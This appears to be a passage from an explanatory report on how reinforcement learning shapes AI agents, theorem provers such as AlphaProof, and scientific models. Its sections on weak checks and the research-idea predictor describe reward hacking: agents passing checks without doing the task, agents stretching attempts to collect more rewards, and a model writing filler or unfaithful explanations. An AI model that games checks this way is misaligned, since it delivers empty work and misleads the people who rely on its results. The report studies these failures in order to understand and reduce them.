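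With access to the terminal, the model's AIME score rose from 72.2 to 93.3 per cent, partly because it had learned to use the terminal for geometry problems. Zhai and colleagues saw no improvement in maths after RL with a search tool, but their maths test allowed no tools. The AIME gain may therefore come more from better use of the terminal than from better mathematics.

The difference in training probably explains much of the disagreement. Ivison and colleagues trained on 13,565 tasks from nine areas of terminal work, then tested on new tasks that also used a terminal. Xi and colleagues trained in one narrow environment at a time, then tested in environments with a different subject and different available actions. RL gains seem to carry over more easily when the tools stay similar.

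Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* that agents trained by imitation and agents trained by reinforcement learning (RL) both got worse when the requests, tools, results or subject changed. In a 2025 experiment described by Understanding AI, further imitation training made models worse at unfamiliar problems, while models trained with RL did almost as well on them as on familiar ones. RL may therefore transfer better than imitation but still fall well short of giving models a general skill.

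### Passing the check without doing the task

RL reinforces whatever passes the check. If a task asks for a sorted report of server errors and the check only tests whether a file with the right name exists, an empty file with that name earns the full reward.

In 2026, Yang and colleagues trained agents with 27 billion parameters and rewarded them for each check they passed. The agents learned to prolong their attempts so that they could pass more checks, and the number of turns kept growing. Even with a penalty for length, attempts grew beyond 50 turns. With the 122-billion-parameter model, attempts instead levelled off at about 21 turns.

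Weak checks are common in automatically generated tasks. Ivison and colleagues had a language model review the tasks, and it judged that 76.4 per cent had checks too weak to require a correct solution and 10.9 per cent revealed the answer. The team had the tasks repaired and repeated the RL. Training on the original tasks had raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score on the easier benchmark from 49.4 to 59.8 per cent. Training on the repaired tasks instead raised it to 65.6 per cent.

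## What reinforcement learning contributes to scientific problem solving

A program can verify every step of a formal proof, so training in mathematics can largely avoid the weak checks that cause trouble in agentic training. AI systems solved several long-open mathematical problems in 2026, but the companies behind them have published too little about the training to show how much RL contributed. In chemistry and other empirical sciences, checks are slower or cover only part of what matters, and there is less evidence that RL helps.

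### Why proofs make good rewards

A model can reach the right numerical answer through faulty reasoning, but it can't produce a valid formal proof that way. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and its core program, the kernel, verifies that each step follows from the ones before. Users build a proof with commands called tactics. To prove that some prime is larger than n, for example, one tactic can define p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The remaining goals are to show that p is prime and that p is larger than n.

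These checks take little compute, and it is very hard to get an invalid proof past them, but developers still have to take care. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for gaps in unfinished proofs, and DeepMind's AlphaProof rejects any tactic that relies on it (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). The kernel also cannot check whether a formal statement means what people intended, so a badly translated problem can have a valid but useless proof.

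### How AlphaProof learned

AlphaProof is the clearest published case of RL in mathematics. Its 3-billion-parameter transformer takes the current state of a proof, suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A search program uses these outputs to explore the most promising routes, as in AlphaZero.

The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a public library of mathematics in Lean. RL needed many more problems than people had written in Lean, so a version of Google's Gemini model translated about a million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million formal statements. Some translations were wrong, but they were still useful for practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them.

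During RL, AlphaProof repeated a cycle:

1. A program assigns a statement and a compute budget, and chooses at random whether AlphaProof should prove or disprove the statement.
2. The search tries tactics in Lean until it completes the task or runs out of budget.
3. Lean verifies the result.
4. Training adjusts the network to suggest the tactics that worked and to estimate the remaining steps more accurately.

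AlphaProof loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, the score depends only on the part that needs the most tactics. Two parts that need two and eight more tactics score −8, while two that need five each score −5, although both pairs need ten in total. AlphaProof therefore learns to split problems into parts of similar difficulty.

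The main RL run used about 80,000 chip-days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's AI chips running for 20 days. As training continued, the system solved a growing share of unfamiliar problems with the same amount of search, starting from the fine-tuned model's level. The finished version solved about 30 per cent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with a search of 300 simulated steps. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

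That is better evidence of a wider range than a rise in single-attempt accuracy would be, because the earlier versions had many chances to find rare proofs during the extra search. It doesn't show whether RL taught AlphaProof new kinds of argument or made it better at choosing familiar steps.

### Training on variants of a single problem

If AlphaProof never solves a hard problem, that problem gives it no successful proof to learn from. Hubert and colleagues address this with test-time RL. A program generates variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trains on them using the same RL cycle. It can solve some of these variants, and what it learns from them can help with the original.

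The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two sets that AlphaProof had not trained on. The Putnam is a mathematics competition for undergraduates.

| Method | Average compute per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 2 chip-minutes | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| Search | 12 chip-hours | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| Test-time RL | 50 chip-days | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| Test-time RL | 500 chip-days | 58.3 | 56.1 |

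The largest test-time RL budget is 1,000 times the largest search budget, so extra compute may explain much of the gain from test-time RL. On the IMO problems, a 360-fold increase in search compute added 10.5 points. At the same rate per tenfold increase, another 1,000-fold increase would have added about 12 points, compared with 14.6 from test-time RL. Search might well have levelled off before then, but a fair test would give both methods the same compute.

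At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five human contestants solved. Each solution took two to three days of test-time RL. A separate geometry system solved a fourth problem, bringing the total to 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean, and where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model generated hundreds of candidate answers for AlphaProof to test.

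AlphaProof failed on both combinatorics problems. Even with test-time RL, it solved only 20.3 per cent of past IMO problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6 per cent in algebra and 75.7 per cent in number theory. Lean checks proofs equally strictly in all three subjects, so an exact reward was not enough to make AlphaProof equally good at them.

### From competition problems to open ones

General language models soon matched such specialised systems. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that an experimental OpenAI model achieved a gold-medal score on the 2025 IMO problems without tools, writing its proofs in ordinary language. In May 2026, another OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an 80-year-old question in geometry. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, OpenAI described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that had no special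 training in mathematics.

OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. An early version of GPT-6 Astra found ten results using tokens that would have cost customers about $2,000 in total. People worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers, and the model then wrote each argument in Lean.

In September, OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow could ever break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. A fluid at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time while its total energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents working at once produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra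 then spent 17 hours formalising and verifying it in Lean.

The model had help from tools and people. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI's staff assigned different versions of the problem to different groups and moved more agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success on a related problem. They also used Codex, the company's coding agent, to pass useful ideas between groups.

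The October release depended much less on this kind of coordination. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented results from the same model, which used on average about as much compute per result as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families of results, and says that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems. If each family corresponds to a different problem, the model solved or made progress on about 9 per cent of them.

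Many of the October proofs have Lean versions, and Constantin reports that OpenAI warned some of the others could contain mistakes. The results include a proof, for one special class of geometric objects, of the Hodge conjecture, which is another Millennium Prize Problem.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about the training

OpenAI has said very little about how it trained these models. In 2025 it said that its IMO model drew on recent advances in RL, according to The Decoder. For the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof and the October papers, OpenAI said only that training had begun on 28 August and was still going on. It did not mention RL or give scores for an earlier stage of the model when it announced the proof or the papers.

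The dates suggest that OpenAI probably started from a pre-trained model. By 1 September, four days into the training, it had seen what it called a step change in performance, whereas Reflection AI needed almost four weeks to pre-train its Beam model. The new training could have been RL, more next-token prediction or both.

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes from First Proof, a set of research problems. OpenAI researcher James R. Lee tested a model on them while the company was training it to reason more rigorously. The model solved two problems at first and, by the company's estimate, at least three more as training continued. That suggests the training helped, but later versions also had more chances to solve the remaining problems, and staff sometimes suggested what to retry. Lee does not separate the effect of RL from that of any other training.

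These results reflect the combined effect of pre-training, post-training, long thinking and tools. OpenAI would have to give the base model the same problems and compute to measure what training after pre-training added. This later training would account for most of the ability if the base model made progress on 30 of the 372 problems, but not if it made progress on 250. OpenAI's published results are compatible with either outcome.

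Constantin reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians has asked AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result. That would make systems easier to compare, but readers still couldn't tell how much RL contributed.

### Whether a checker can replace human ideas

A proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unfamiliar its ideas, so rewarding a model for proofs that pass does not confine it to human mathematics. Silver and Sutton expect such feedback to take AI beyond human knowledge, while Byrnes doubts that a checker alone is enough.

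AlphaProof's results cannot settle the dispute, because its training relied on human proofs and problems. Hubert and colleagues note that competition problems use a fixed library of known concepts. Research also requires adding new concepts to that library, which they call theory building.

AlphaProof's reward does little to encourage theory building. A new definition that takes ten steps to set up and saves one step in each of a thousand later proofs would be very valuable to mathematicians, but it would lower the score on the proof that introduced it. RL could reward theory building only if it also credited a definition for its use in later proofs.

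Mathematicians' accounts of recent AI proofs are mixed. The unit distance proof used ideas they already knew. It is less clear whether the same is true of work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, who used AI to study equations for fluids without viscosity. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, writes that they worked for almost a year before their breakthrough in August.

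According to Scientific American, Lean confirmed that the pair's proof was correct, but Buckmaster found the AI-written explanation barely readable. The two began working through the proof step by step and rewriting it for other researchers. The explanation may have been hard to read because the proof's ideas were new or because the writing was poor.

The two also disagree with OpenAI about where the idea for its Navier–Stokes proof came from. Buckmaster alleges the company turned to "forcing", the use of an outside force, after hearing about their work. OpenAI acknowledges that rumours prompted its effort but says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication. It also says the proofs differ significantly, and its own result for fluids without viscosity used no outside force. But it could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products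 had helped improve its models.

Whichever account is right, the model had trained on human mathematics and its agents could look up more. The proof is strong evidence that a system with that background can settle questions that people could not, but it does not show whether RL with a checker could have done so without that background.

### Chemistry and the cost of real experiments

In an empirical science, the most reliable reward comes from an experiment. If each attempt needed a one-week experiment and a laboratory could run 1,000 at a time, the roughly 5.3 million attempts that DeepSeek-R1-Zero made during RL would take about a century. Developers therefore look for questions whose answers a program can check without a new experiment.

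FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI for science, took this approach with ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) explains how the model learned to design, complete and modify molecules and to plan how to make them. It mostly worked with SMILES, a notation that describes a molecule as a line of text. Aspirin, for example, is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O.

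A program can quickly check that a text string describes a possible molecule with nine carbon atoms and four oxygen atoms. It is much harder to tell from the text whether a new molecule will dissolve in water or whether a proposed way of making it will work. A chemistry reward can therefore measure a molecule's structure exactly and still miss the property a chemist needs.

FutureHouse trained ether0 by alternating reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and distillation. The resulting model could solve chemistry questions that models without long reasoning often could not. This is evidence for the training process as a whole, but it does not show how much RL contributed, because distillation also taught ether0 by imitation and the comparison was with other models rather than with the model ether0 started from.

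The training was also narrow. Most of it involved organic molecules, so FutureHouse did not expect ether0 to do well at inorganic chemistry, such as generating crystal structures. The starting model had learned to use tools, but the chemistry training did not include them. Some reasoning skill may carry over between sciences. In Shan Yang's tests, RL mainly on maths made models slightly more reliable at physics. But better reasoning would not give a model facts about crystals that it had never learned.

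### Predicting which research ideas will work

Past experiments can also provide rewards. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026), a model reads a research goal and two ideas for reaching it, then predicts which scored higher on a published benchmark. The researchers built 11,488 such pairs from papers on language processing. A prediction counts as correct only if the model picks the right idea in both orderings of the pair, so random guessing would score 25 per cent.

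Some versions of Qwen3-8B learned to name the winner without reasoning, while others first learned to imitate explanations drawn from papers and were then trained with RL. The last two columns show results on ideas from other fields and on a separate set of pairs that another team collected.

| Training | Main test | Other fields | Separate set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with reasoning | 25.3 | 12.6 | 20.1 |
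| Imitating the correct choice | 77.1 | 45.7 | 63.4 |
| Imitating explanations | 37.5 | 29.3 | not reported |
| RL alone, with DAPO | 72.7 | 46.0 | 65.9 |
| Imitating explanations, then RL with DAPO | 71.4 | 48.4 | 61.8 |
| Imitating explanations, then RL with Dr. GRPO | 71.4 | 49.1 | 67.5 |

RL greatly improved the model, whether or not it had imitated explanations first. On the main test, all the RL versions in the table also beat GPT-5, which scored 61.1 per cent without training on the task. But simply imitating the correct choice worked better than RL on that test, and RL had no consistent advantage on the other two tests.

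One reason may be that there are only two choices. When the model learns that its guess was wrong, it also learns which choice was right, so the reward gives it the same information as the correct label.

The model trained with RL alone stopped writing its reasoning partway through training. It could still earn the reward for a correct choice and the smaller reward for using the required format. When Mule and colleagues added a penalty for responses under 600 characters, the model repeated three or four sentences before giving its choice. It was about as accurate as the version whose explanations stayed coherent, so the visible reasoning seems to have contributed little to the predictions.

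When the researchers used DAPO for RL, first training the model to imitate explanations prevented this collapse. With Dr. GRPO, the explanations still became shorter and superficial. The model sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent", even though the descriptions contained no dates. An explanation that reads well may have little to do with how the model made its choice, because the reward depended only on the choice and the format.

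### Rewards for work that is hard to check

Automatic checks do not cover many important parts of science, such as choosing a good question or planning an informative experiment. Developers often use another language model to judge these instead. They may give it a rubric, which lists criteria such as novelty, feasibility and clarity, and turn its marks into a reward. For example, a plan that meets seven of ten criteria could receive a reward of 0.7.

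A rubric makes the judge's task more specific, but the model may learn to write plans that only sound feasible. Mule and colleagues point out that an idea can be novel and well argued and still fail when someone tries it. They suggest using their predictors as reward models for AI research agents, because the predictors learned from actual results rather than opinions.

The accuracy of such a predictor limits how far RL can safely optimise against it. The version with coherent explanations was right on 71.4 per cent of pairs in the main test. The trained versions gave the same verdict on more than 85 per cent of pairs when the order was swapped, so this version was right at most about 84 per cent of the time even when its verdict was consistent. A predictor this accurate could still help a researcher choose which ideas to try first.

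An agent trained with RL could also exploit the predictor's biases. Most trained versions of the predictor favoured newer ideas on the easiest pairs, so the agent might learn to make its proposals sound fashionable. In other fields, every version was right on fewer than half the pairs. Mule and colleagues have not yet shown how well their predictors would work in a system that generates ideas.

A developer could limit this problem by running some of the proposed experiments and retraining the predictor on the results. But experiments are slow, and a good idea can fail because someone carried it out badly, so even a real result can be a noisy reward.

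Some parts of mathematics are also hard to check. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem is interesting or the explanation is clear. Hubert and colleagues regard mathematical taste as an open problem for AI, and OpenAI has promised clearer explanations and better citations in future releases. A reward for valid proofs alone wouldn't train a model to choose interesting theorems or explain its proofs clearly.
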